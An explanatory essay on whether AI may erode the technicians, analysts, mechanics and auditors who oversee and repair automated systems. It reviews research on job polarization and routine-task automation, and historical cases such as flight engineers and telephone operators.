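# Will Automation Erode the Mid-Level Workforce That Oversees and Repairs Automated Systems?

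## Who oversees and repairs automated systems, and why might they disappear?

Automation hands work to machines or programs that carry it out without a person directing each step, but it seldom removes people altogether. Someone still watches the control board, sorts the alarms, works out why a system has stopped, replaces the broken part, and occasionally checks that the system does what its owners believe it does. An oversight worker is anyone whose job includes monitoring, diagnosing, correcting, repairing or auditing an automated system. Many are technicians, support staff and analysts, and few have "oversight" in their job title.

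AI may take over the work of the people who oversee and repair automated systems, as earlier machines took over much of the work of clerks and machine operators. If it does, too few people may be left who know how to check what AI systems do. The European Union's AI Act already depends on such people, because it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines that oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when they see a risk. Intervening can mean correcting a single output, halting a process, passing a decision to someone more senior or sending the system back for retraining. According to the paper, the work is usually divided among several people: an operator who watches single outputs, an expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who study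 the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer. An overseer needs the authority to act and enough understanding to see that something is wrong, and the worry about a vanishing workforce is mainly that this understanding will be lost.

### Five kinds of oversight work

Power plant operators read meters and gauges, look for signs of operating problems, and start, stop or adjust equipment, according to *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, an entry in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to occupations. The work demands constant attention, and operators need several years of on-site training to become fully competent.

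Information security analysts do a good deal of triage, which means sorting warnings by urgency so that the serious ones get attention first. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, they watch an organisation's computer networks for breaches, investigate any that occur and respond to security alerts.

Help-desk technicians diagnose faults from customers' descriptions, which are often poor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Support Specialists* also lists the less visible duty of telling managers about recurring faults.

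Industrial machinery mechanics repair the machines in factories, refineries and pipelines. According to O*NET OnLine, a US database of occupations, they read machine error messages and question operators to find the fault, replace parts, and then run the machine to check whether the repair worked.

An audit is a systematic examination against stated criteria. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* describes information technology auditors as specialists who review the controls on an organisation's computer systems to make sure that its data come from a reliable source. An AI audit examines an AI system or its developer in the same way, but the auditor must also be independent of the people who built the system.

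The table compares the five occupations. The 2025 pay figure for accountants and auditors, from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, covers the whole profession, not only those who audit computer systems.

| Work | Example occupation | Usual way in | Median US pay, 2025 | Projected change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers | High school diploma, then long training on the job | $105,080 | −4% (2025–35) |
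| Triage | Information security analysts | Bachelor's degree and some related experience | $129,180 | +21% (2025–35) |
| Diagnose | Computer support specialists | Some college, an associate's degree or certificates | $62,890 | −3% (2024–34) |
| Repair | Industrial machinery mechanics | Vocational training, related experience or an associate's degree | $64,520 | +7% or more (2024–34) |
| Audit | Accountants and auditors | Bachelor's degree | $83,680 | +5% (2024–34) |

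The median annual wage for all US workers in 2025 was $50,980. Official forecasters expect two of the five occupations to shrink and three to grow, which is one reason to doubt that oversight workers will all fare the same.

### Middle-skill, mid-level and entry-level

Discussions of AI "hollowing out the middle" often conflate three groups. Middle-skill workers are in occupations near the middle of the pay or education range, such as clerk, machine operator or technician. Mid-level workers are past the entry stage of their career but below its senior ranks, in any occupation. Entry-level workers are still at the entry stage.

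One person can pass through all of these categories. A 22-year-old help-desk technician is an entry-level worker in a middle-skill occupation. Ten years later, the same person may be a security analyst, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes as a common move. That makes them a mid-level worker in an occupation that pays two and a half times the national median. A factory mechanic, by contrast, can rise from apprentice to the most senior person in the workshop without leaving a middle-skill occupation.

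Whether a job counts as mid-level can also depend on whether it is ranked by pay or by education. Power plant operators typically start with a high school diploma and earn about twice the national median, so they rank towards the bottom by education and towards the top by pay. Neither measure counts their years of training after high school.

Research on earlier automation mostly compares occupations, while much of the recent research on AI compares workers by age. For example, the economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, takes as one starting point a relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A loss of beginners' jobs does not immediately reduce the number of mid-level workers, but it may do so later because fewer people will have gained experience in the occupation.

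### Doing the work and judging it

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, which are single pieces of work such as lubricating a bearing or preparing a tax return. A task is routine if it follows explicit rules closely enough for someone to write it as a program, as adding up a column of figures does. Finding out why the total looks wrong is often not routine. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that until recently automation was roughly limited to routine tasks. They think AI has changed this, and that a task is now protected from automation if it is hard to measure whether someone has done it well.

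AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or of how much people already use AI to do it. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which places occupations in four grades from low to very high. The Bureau warns that exposure does not imply job loss. Its grades do not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, and the estimate of what AI could do is based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier, which is now very old.

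Exposure also does not indicate which part of a task the person was needed for. Gan distinguishes execution, which is producing a first version of an output such as code, a report or a calculation, from evaluation, which is judging whether that output is correct and fit for use. A mechanic executes by fitting a new part, then evaluates the repair by checking how the machine runs when it restarts. Most occupations involve both, and AI may be able to do some of each.

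The last term, verification capacity, is what society stands to lose. It means people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of a software team that reviews changes with the help of an automated analysis service. The service works well and speeds up reviewing, so the team has little reason to practise without it. When the service goes down, the policy document says that experienced staff will review the changes instead. The staff are available, but that doesn't show that they can still find the errors. Verification capacity concerns only whether people still have the skill, so Gan and Gan distinguish its loss from two problems that look the same from outside. An expert may have lost track of the current situation, or a competent reviewer may defer to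 the machine.

### The worry as a chain of claims

The basis for this worry predates modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation," which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) restates for the present. Automating a process leaves people with the hardest tasks, weakens the skills those tasks require by giving people less practice, and assigns people to monitoring, which they do poorly for long stretches.

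Bainbridge also warned that the people then monitoring automated plants relied on skills from their earlier manual work, which later operators could not be expected to have. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar danger in the work that AI takes over, and call it the "Missing Junior Loop." They argue that people become experts through years of doing ordinary work, so automating beginners' work removes the way later experts would develop. Combined with the history of automation, these warnings form an argument with five claims.

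1. Earlier automation removed jobs in middle-skill occupations.
2. AI now does analyst, support and troubleshooting work that earlier automation could not reach.
3. Doing that work is how people learn to check it.
4. Employers will not replace the training that disappears with the work.
5. Some years later, too few people are able to oversee and audit AI systems.

The historical pattern is the least essential part of the argument. Economists call it job polarization, in which employment grows in high-paid and low-paid occupations while the share in the middle falls. But if earlier machines took over routine tasks, and troubleshooting is mostly not routine, the record could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what will happen to troubleshooters. AI could also remove these jobs even if no earlier machine had.

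AI can clearly do much of the work. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with only broad instructions. Anthropic's AI model Claude worked under Gan's direction on Gan's October 2026 paper, which separates execution from evaluation. Claude derived and checked algebra, wrote the code that processed the data and ran the estimates, and edited the draft. Gan then checked the output.

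It is less certain whether the jobs will disappear along with the tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employers to need fewer help-desk technicians as chatbots take on troubleshooting, while some of the remaining technicians move to harder cases. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts a loss of 752,100 jobs in office and administrative support occupations between 2025 and 2035, and growth of 7.3 percent in computer and mathematical occupations. The Bureau says it generally adjusts for new technologies conservatively, so its projections would be slow to reflect a sudden change.

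The argument depends most on the claim about learning. If people can learn to check a kind of work without having done it for years, AI could put help desk staff and analysts out of work and still leave oversight intact. Gan and Gan accept that simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises might replace routine production as training, and that some forms of AI assistance might even improve learning. They would measure this task by task, and they warn that hours spent on a course do not prove skill.

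Employers may still decide to train workers. Fortune (2026) reports that IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring, partly to build more durable skills, and that Salesforce announced 1,000 places for graduates and interns. Both firms sell AI and have only announced these plans, and hiring graduates does not ensure that they learn to find errors unaided. In a few trades, training is not solely the employer's decision. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States, for example, must hold a licence and pass annual and periodic exams to keep it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

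Whether there are too few overseers depends on how much work they have to check. A constant number becomes too few if AI multiplies the output that needs checking, but a shrinking number may suffice if machines can do part of the checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes how a smaller pool of evaluators would raise the cost of checking each item, until checking was no longer worthwhile even in fields where it is today. Nobody has observed this yet, and Gan describes the prediction as untested. If a generation of beginners is missing, the number of senior people does not change until those beginners would have become senior.

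### Two rival expectations

Some economists expect oversight work to become scarcer and better paid, because when AI makes execution cheap, the expensive part of production is knowing whether to trust the result. Catalini and colleagues regard the human capacity to validate outcomes, audit behaviour and take responsibility as the limit on economic growth, and expect income to go to people who can supply it. They also coined the term Missing Junior Loop, and the two views are consistent because a shortage makes a skill more expensive. High pay can attract new overseers if the training still exists somewhere. If the beginners' jobs were the training, high pay mostly rewards people who learned the trade before those jobs disappeared. Some overseers may not gain at all. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites earlier economic work in which cheaper prediction raises the value of human judgment for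 some tasks and lowers it for others.

The other expectation is that AI will do the overseeing. An automated checker is a tool, possibly an AI model itself, that looks for errors in work done by people or machines. If such checkers become good enough, a shortage of human ones would do little harm. Gan and Gan accept much of this. While a checker works well, extra human skill usually catches fewer additional errors, so an organisation may be sensible to keep less of it. They worry about what happens when the checker fails or meets a case outside the range its makers tested. Catalini and colleagues are more sceptical, because two AI systems can share blind spots. The second then approves the first's mistakes, and people feel safer than they are. Gan builds a model on the assumption that people will always do some of the evaluation, because organisations cannot fully delegate certification,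 liability and responsibility for a judgment. That assumption depends on law and institutions as much as on technology, and all of these can change.

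## Did earlier automation hollow out middle-skill jobs?

The share of workers in middle-paid occupations has fallen for decades in the United States and Western Europe. Economists mostly accept this, but they disagree about the cause and about whether people who would once have held those jobs ended up in better or worse ones. The standard account comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) and holds that computers took over routine work, most of which was in middle-paid occupations.

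### The routine-task model

Autor and colleagues begin with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched onto cards. They argue that computers are still machines of this kind. A computer carries out stored instructions very quickly, so it can take over a task only if someone can write the instructions. This rules out many tasks that most adults find easy. People can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but they cannot fully explain how they do it. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell." Know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down is called tacit knowledge.

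Tasks can be routine or non-routine, and either information work or manual work, which gives four groups. The table shows the paper's examples and predictions for each.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information work** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Computers make workers more productive. |
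| **Manual work** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

The formal model leaves out non-routine manual work and describes production with one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine work by people, C is the work of computers, and N is non-routine work by people. The number β is between 0 and 1 and sets how much non-routine work matters in production. Adding R and C means that a computer can fully replace a person at routine work. N is a separate term because only people can do non-routine work.

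When the price of computing falls, the routine wage falls in step, because no employer will pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs. Employers also want more routine work done now that it is cheaper, and this makes non-routine work more valuable. A lawyer, for example, gets more done when a full search of past cases is quick. If β is one half, a 1 percent fall in the price of computing lowers the routine wage by 1 percent and raises the non-routine wage by about 1 percent. Some workers who could do either kind of work therefore switch to the non-routine kind, so fewer people do routine work even though more of it gets done.

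The middle of the pay range shrinks because routine workers, such as bookkeepers, telephone operators and machine operators, were concentrated there, not because the equation has a term for middle pay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made the same point in a 2020 review of the research. Later versions of the theory also predict growth in low-paid work, because some displaced workers cannot move up and instead take jobs that computers cannot do, such as cleaning and food service. Employment should then grow at both ends of the pay range, a pattern called job polarization.

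### Evidence from tasks, places and countries

To test the model, Autor and colleagues needed data on what people did at work. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government guide whose examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They matched these ratings to census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. They then scored each kind of task against its 1960 distribution, so that the 1960 average was 50.

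Between 1970 and 1998, the score for routine information work fell by 8.7 points and the score for routine manual work by 4.3. The score for analytic work rose by 6.8 points, and the score for work that involves managing or communicating with people rose by 11.5. The fall in routine information work was much steeper for women, who held most clerical jobs. Their score dropped from 54.8 to 41.6 between 1980 and 1998, while men's dropped from 50.0 to 46.6.

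These shifts could have many causes, so the researchers also compared 140 industries. The industries that took up computers fastest lost the most routine information work. The link was weak and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, and it grew stronger in each later decade. In the 1990s, routine information work fell at an average rate of 3.6 points a decade within industries. The estimates imply almost no fall in an industry whose computer use did not grow. This is good evidence that computers mattered, but they were far from the only influence, since differences in computer use accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation between industries that decade. The job ratings were also rough, especially for service work.

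David Autor and David Dorn looked for the same effect across places in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013). They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work, and compared zones that had started with a lot of routine work with zones that had started with little. Between 1980 and 2005, the routine-heavy zones adopted computers faster, and their less-educated workers moved into service jobs in greater numbers. Pay in those zones grew most at the top and bottom. A purely national trend would not produce these differences between zones, but places that specialised in routine work may also have differed in other ways that affected the results.

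In *Explaining job polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) found that the American pattern also held in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. Their 2011 working version, which covers the years to 2006, measures hours worked in four low-paid, nine middling and eight high-paid occupation groups. The low-paid groups gained relative to the middling ones in all 16 countries, and the high-paid groups did so in every country except Portugal. Office clerks, craft workers and machine operators lost ground, while managers, professionals and "associate professionals" gained. Among the low-paid groups, care, catering, cleaning and security work grew, but shop work did not.

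People who look after machines were in both the growing and the shrinking occupational groups. The international classification of occupations counts many technicians as associate professionals, whose share grew, and machinery mechanics as craft workers, whose share shrank. We therefore cannot infer what is happening to repair work from a decline in "the middle" as a whole.

Employers can also cut middle-skill jobs by moving them abroad. This is hard to separate from automation, because tasks with clear rules are often easy both to program and to send overseas. Goos and colleagues estimated how demand for each occupation changed within industries, and related the change to how routine the occupation was and how easily its work could move abroad. Routineness explained more of the change than offshoring did, and changes in the institutions that set wages explained little.

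They also measured the extra demand that arises when new techniques make products cheaper, which simpler studies miss. In their example, a new technique halves the labour needed to make a hamburger patty. Hamburgers become cheaper, so people buy more of them. Bakers then hire more people to make buns, and fewer patty-makers lose their jobs than if demand had stayed the same. In the European data, this extra demand reduced polarization but did not eliminate it. Oversight workers could benefit as the bun-makers do if automating production increases the number of systems that need watching and repairing.

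FEPS's later policy study, *Job polarisation has increased inequality across Western Europe*, used the same three pay groups. It found polarization in Norway and every long-standing member of the European Union, but the pace was slowing.

### Did low-paid work really grow?

The strongest criticism, from Hunt and Nunn (2019), concerns the bottom of the American pay range. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, they first object to treating an occupation's average pay as if all its workers earned it. In 1983, only three of 330 occupations had average pay as low as that of the lowest-paid tenth of workers. People who earned a little less than the median were spread almost evenly from the worst-paid occupations to the best-paid. Between 1973 and 2018, 86 percent of the rise in wage inequality happened within occupations. A fall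 in the share of middle-paid occupations is therefore weak evidence about middle-paid workers.

Hunt and Nunn sorted workers by their own hourly wage instead. They drew four pay bands that each held a quarter of US workers in 1979, adjusted the limits only for inflation, and counted the workers in each band every year. In 2018 dollars, the bottom band ended at $11.71 an hour and the top band began above $25.25. By 2018 the top band held 35 percent of workers and the bottom band 18 percent, which left about 47 percent in the two middle bands, down from 50 percent in 1979. By this measure, the middle shrank only slightly, and the reason was growth at the top.

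The improvement was uneven, and much of it came from the workforce becoming older and better educated. Women moved steadily up through the bands for most of the period, but men moved down in the 1980s and only partly recovered. Hunt and Nunn calculated that if age and education had stayed at their 1979 levels, the bottom band would have grown and the upper two would have shrunk. Even then, jobs would not have polarized, because the top would not have grown along with the bottom.

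They then returned to occupations to see when the low-paid ones had started to grow. The US Census Bureau redefines its occupation codes every ten years, and the 2000 codes differed so much from the old ones that the usual conversion leaves sudden jumps in the data. A large household survey used both sets of codes from 2000 to 2002, so the effect of the change can be measured. With the old codes, low-paid occupations barely grew between 1989 and 2000. With the new codes for 2000, they appear to have grown considerably, much as Autor had found for the 1990s.

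After correcting for the change, Hunt and Nunn found no upward trend in the share of low-paid occupations until about 2002. The share then rose until about 2012 and later lost most of that gain. Computers and factory automation had spread, and wage inequality had been rising, long before 2002, so Hunt and Nunn conclude that computers cannot explain both the growth of low-paid occupations and the rise in inequality. The survey also changed its design in 1994, and one assumption behind their correction is that employment did not really change that year. The assumption is reasonable, because the years on either side show almost no change.

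Other researchers had already found problems with the conversion of occupation codes. In *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, Lefter and Sand (2011) tried two other ways of making the codes consistent. With both, the 1990s looked very similar to the 1980s, whereas earlier studies had found that polarization began in the 1990s.

Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt raised a different problem with timing in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality* (2013), a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They found that middle-wage occupations had been losing ground to higher-wage ones since the 1950s, when hardly any workplace had a computer. They also questioned the U-shaped employment growth curves that economists use to show polarization, because occupations with similar pay grew at very different rates and the curves therefore fit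 the data very poorly.

The critics disagree about whether polarization occurred in the 2000s. Mishel wrote in *Timing matters*, a post for the institute, that it did not, while Hunt and Nunn see it clearly between 2000 and 2010 and in no other period. It is hard to know how much to rely on the pattern when finding it depends so heavily on the data and the definition.

### How much of the computer explanation survives

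Supporters of the theory can point to workers without a college degree, whom Autor had already examined separately in *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (2019). Hunt and Nunn acknowledge that the proportion of these workers in low-paid occupations has been rising. The rise can disappear from the national figures because this group is shrinking. Suppose that 80 of every 100 workers have no degree and 15 percent of those 80, or 12 people, are in low-paid occupations. A generation later, only 60 in 100 have no degree, but 18 percent of those 60, or about 11 people, are in low-paid occupations. The national share has fallen, although a worker without a degree is now more likely to be in a low-paid occupation.

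Hunt and Nunn accept that rising education could hide polarization in this way, but say this would be difficult to test. Holding education constant isn't enough, because each additional graduate is unlikely to reduce the number of low-paid workers by as much as one would estimate from workforce data from a single point in time.

Supporters of the theory now partly agree with their critics about wages. Autor wrote in 2015 that computers had contributed strongly to polarization in employment, but that he did not generally expect this to polarize wages unless workers were scarce. If many displaced workers move into cleaning and catering, they hold down pay there. Polarization in jobs and polarization in pay are therefore separate claims, and most of Hunt and Nunn's evidence concerns the link between them.

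The dispute is partly about what "polarization" means. Hunt and Nunn count a change as polarization only if the low-paid share of employment rises. Other economists require only that it grow more, or shrink less, than the middle-paid share. Goos and colleagues use this relative definition in their European comparisons. Some sociologists call the same change "upgrading" in European countries where the low-paid share fell.

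Mishel and colleagues' finding about the 1950s is harder to answer, but the 2003 task data help. Autor and colleagues found that both kinds of routine work were still increasing in the 1960s. The decline began later, mostly in industries that were adopting computers. The mid-century shift towards better-paid occupations therefore probably had other causes, such as the growth of management and the professions, and computers later contributed to it. But machines had also replaced repetitive manual labour throughout the Industrial Revolution, so a decline that began before computers may still be partly due to automation.

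The same data fit less well with the idea that displaced workers moved into manual jobs that computers could not do. Non-routine manual work declined in every decade from 1960 to 1998. However, the measure of such work was coordination of eye, hand and foot, which describes a truck driver's job better than a care assistant's.

For the question of who will oversee automated systems, whether machines reduced the amount of routine work people did matters much more than whether low-paid service work grew in the 1990s. The evidence that machines did reduce routine work is fairly good. It comes from comparisons of tasks, industries, places and countries, and the dispute over American occupation codes affects only part of it. The evidence that computers caused the whole decline of middle-paid occupations is much weaker.

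### Why AI may not follow the old pattern

The routine-task model assumes that people must write the instructions a computer follows. In 2003, Autor and colleagues wrote that tasks demanding flexibility and general problem-solving "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization." They quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who had observed a few years earlier that the language programs of the time failed on idioms and metaphors. In a footnote, they described neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns, as a technology under development that had played little part in the changes they were studying.

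Today's AI models are neural networks that learn from examples, so nobody has to spell out the rules, and tacit knowledge no longer protects a task in the way the 2003 paper assumed. The paper lists legal writing and medical diagnosis among the tasks in which computers would strongly complement workers, because a computer could not do the work itself. AI can now draft a contract or suggest a diagnosis. It may still complement these workers, but the original reason for expecting this no longer holds.

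Suppose that AI can do non-routine work as well as people can, so that N in the equation becomes N + A, where A is the work of AI. The price of AI then limits the non-routine wage, just as the price of computing limited the routine one, and workers can no longer escape that limit by moving from routine to non-routine tasks. This is an extreme case, because AI does not yet replace people perfectly at most jobs, and someone often has to check what it produces. Many outcomes are possible between the old model and this one, depending on which tasks AI can do well enough without supervision.

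Pay is also a poor guide to which jobs are at risk. Computers affected middle-paid jobs because that was where the routine work was, but AI can now do a good deal of analytic work, which is often well paid. In manual work, software can suggest that a bearing has failed, but a mechanic still has to get to the machine and replace it. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that it matters whether a machine takes over the expert or the inexpert part of a job, so the effect may differ even between two occupations in which AI does an equal share of the work.

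### What the record can and cannot forecast

The past suggests that when a machine can do a task acceptably and its price keeps falling, employers generally use fewer people for that task. If AI can triage security alerts or answer help-desk questions at low cost, this record gives no reason to expect people to keep doing as much of either.

Most of these studies measure an occupation's share of employment, which can fall even if the number of people in the occupation does not. If the share falls from 30 to 25 percent while total employment grows by a fifth, the number stays the same. A share can also fall without dismissals if employers do not replace people who retire. That would be easier on existing workers but would leave fewer openings for beginners.

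Earlier automation also doesn't show how quickly AI would affect mid-level jobs. American routine work declined over decades, partly because firms had to buy equipment and write programs for each task. An AI model that can do many tasks without a new program for each could spread faster, though employers may hold back where mistakes are expensive.

Past technologies have also differed in how they affected demand for workers. In the nineteenth century, new technology sharply increased demand for clerks because businesses had more information to handle and only people could process it. Computers increased the amount of information again, but they could also do much of the clerical work, so a 1950 forecast that extrapolated from the earlier growth in demand for clerks would have been badly wrong.

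In the original theory, Autor and colleagues expected computers to increase the demand for people who respond to discrepancies and improve production processes, which is much of what analysts and troubleshooters do. They classed monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line as a routine task that a machine could do. In their account, automation took over such monitoring and made it more valuable to know why a reading was wrong. AI can increasingly help with that diagnosis too, and the studies of earlier automation contain no example of a technology that could both monitor and diagnose.

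## What became of the people who monitored and repaired earlier machines?

American repair jobs survived the last few decades of automation much better than clerical and factory jobs, but some jobs that consisted of watching machines disappeared. What happened to a job depended largely on whether automation left enough work to fill it, and whether the remaining tasks were the easy or the hard ones.

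### Repair jobs outlasted the jobs around them

In 1910 the United States had about 140,000 mechanics and repairers, roughly one worker in 300. By 1960 it had 2.5 million, nearly 4 percent of all workers, because factories, farms, offices and homes had acquired so much machinery that needed repair. The share then slipped to 3.6 percent by 2000, as mechanization slowed and machines became more reliable and easier to repair. The share of workers the census classed as "operatives", mostly factory machine workers and drivers, fell much further, from 20 percent in 1950 to 10 percent in 2000.

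The table compares employment in repair, clerical and production work since 1987. The figures up to 2000 come from *Employed persons by major occupation, annual averages, 1987-2000*, an official table that covers all workers. Later figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which leave out part-timers and the self-employed. The occupation codes also differ, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

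| Occupations | All workers, 1987 to 2000 | Change | Full-time employees, 2000 to 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 4.45m to 4.88m | +10% | 4.26m to 4.27m | 0% |
| Clerical | 18.26m to 18.72m | +3% | 15.96m to 12.81m | −20% |
| Machine operators (to 2000), all production workers (from 2000) | 7.99m to 7.32m | −8% | 10.38m to 6.91m | −33% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.4 full-time production employees for every repairer in 2000 and 1.6 in 2025. Factories lost people who ran machines, while the number of repairers stayed the same.

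The clerical decline is harder to interpret because new occupation codes probably moved some workers into other categories. The Bureau's 2025 figure is a fifth below the 2000 level, but its quarterly count fell by 1.9 million between the end of 2019 and the start of 2020, when the new codes took effect. Clerical employment had already fallen by about 13 percent between 2000 and 2019.

Repair employment is also an imprecise measure of how many people keep automated systems running. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Installation, maintenance, and repair occupations had employment of 5.7 million* (2020), the largest employers of installation, maintenance and repair workers were car repair shops, building equipment contractors, real estate firms and car dealers, which together employed more than a quarter of them. A steady national total could therefore hide a fall or rise in factory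 maintenance employment.

### The flight engineer

Large airliners of the 1950s and 1960s, such as the Boeing 707, carried a flight engineer, who sat at an instrument panel behind the two pilots. The engineer monitored the engines, fuel, hydraulics, electrical power and cabin pressure, and diagnosed the problem when a reading looked abnormal.

American rules had required a flight engineer on airliners above a certain weight since the late 1940s. In the 1960s regulators replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and Boeing designed the 737, which entered service in 1968, for two pilots. Pilots' unions argued that a third crew member made flying safer, and several airlines kept one in the 737 for years. In July 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the next generation of jets. The Boeing 767 entered service with a two-person cockpit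 in 1982, and the 757 followed in 1983. By 1989 Boeing had also removed the engineer's seat from its largest airliner with the 747-400.

Automation took over only part of the flight engineer's work. Computers monitored the aircraft's systems and displayed a message when one needed attention, and automatic controls did much of the switching. The rest was too little to justify a third salary, so airlines divided it between the two pilots, who took on the remaining decisions, and mechanics on the ground, who worked from fault records that the computers had stored.

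Flight engineers disappeared gradually, because airlines kept flying older aircraft with three-person crews for decades. At most large American airlines the engineer was by then a junior pilot who could move up to co-pilot, but career engineers who were not pilots had no such next step. New pilots had also used the engineer's seat to learn from two experienced colleagues at work, and airlines lost that stage of training when they removed the seat.

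Removing the third crew member did not visibly reduce safety. Two-pilot jets have had lower accident rates than the three-person jets before them, although the newer jets also had better engines, navigation and warning systems. This is evidence against the idea that removing a human monitor must be dangerous. But engines and fuel pumps have known limits, so an automatic monitor for them is easier to build and test than one for, say, computer attacks, whose methods keep changing.

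### Telephone operators and exchange technicians

Telephone exchanges employed operators, who connected calls by hand, and technicians, who maintained the equipment. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, when it was the largest American firm. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s and finished nearly a century after its invention.

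The company mechanised more than half of its network between 1920 and 1940. Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare young women who reached working age before and after their city's switch. Their summary of the research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, reports that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell swiftly and permanently by 50 to 80 percent after a city's switch.

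Later generations of young women were nevertheless about as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service work grew. The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced individuals from one census to the next and found that, ten years after automation, former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have no job than other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood.

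Mechanical exchanges also created work for technicians, who cleaned and adjusted thousands of moving switches and traced faults through the wiring. Electronic exchanges later automated some of this work. AT&T opened its first large one in Succasunna, New Jersey, in 1965. These exchanges had fewer moving parts, and their programs tested the circuits and indicated which component had probably failed, so a technician could often replace a circuit board without tracing the fault. Remote monitoring then allowed staff at one centre to watch many exchanges, so each exchange needed fewer technicians.

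Young women who might once have become telephone operators took office and service jobs instead, not jobs maintaining the exchanges. The repair jobs that automation creates may therefore be far fewer than the jobs it removes, and may go to different people.

### Mechanics in factories with robots

Factories that install robots may need more mechanics, because robots can break down like other machines. Studies of firms partly support this. The economist Anders Humlum found that Danish manufacturers that adopted robots shifted from production workers towards technical staff, such as skilled technicians and engineers. But that group is much broader than machinery mechanics, and some of the gain probably went to people who design or program production lines.

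German evidence is more relevant to the supply of experienced workers. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues compared local labour markets between 1994 and 2014 and found that robots did not reduce total employment, because growth in business services made up for losses in manufacturing. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. The fall in manufacturing jobs came entirely from firms creating fewer openings for young people. A mechanic in such a factory could have had a secure career while the number of possible successors shrank.

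Neither study has separate results for mechanics, so the evidence for growth in their trade is weaker. It includes the steady national totals and the official forecast of more jobs for industrial machinery mechanics.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Exposure to automation does not explain these differences well. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two clerical occupations that both involved a lot of routine work in 1980. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

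The difference comes from which tasks remained. Computers took over accounting clerks' simple record-keeping and left them with problems that required training. Computers also took over inventory clerks' more specialised tasks, such as checking prices, but left them with counting and stocking. When automation removes an occupation's easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for what remains, and pay therefore rises while employment falls. When it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment rises.

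Neil Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Drivers once had to know local streets in detail. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which lowered pay and brought in many more drivers. Ride-hailing apps spread in the same period, so navigation was probably not the only cause.

The formal model gives each task that needs expertise a number between 0 and 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task numbered *e* or lower, and machines can do every task up to a level *I*, which rises over time. Everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines cannot do. Suppose the hardest task in an occupation is numbered 0.6. When *I* is 0.4, only people with expertise of at least 0.6 can do the job, and their pay rises as machines take over more of the easier tasks. When *I* reaches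 0.6, only generic tasks such as carrying boxes remain, so pay drops suddenly to the level of unskilled work and employment jumps. If *I* rises further, employment slowly declines again as workers move to jobs that machines have made easy more recently.

To test this, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks of 303 American occupations in official descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and matched each occupation with its pay and employment in 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by the words in its description. A word counts as expert if it is rare and appears mostly in one subject, as "elasticity" does in economics. They then used a language model to match tasks by meaning and identify which ones each occupation had kept, lost or gained.

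The word-based measure of expertise is crude, and it underrates executives because their task descriptions are vague. But it predicts pay well, even among occupations whose workers have similar education. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 31 percent more.

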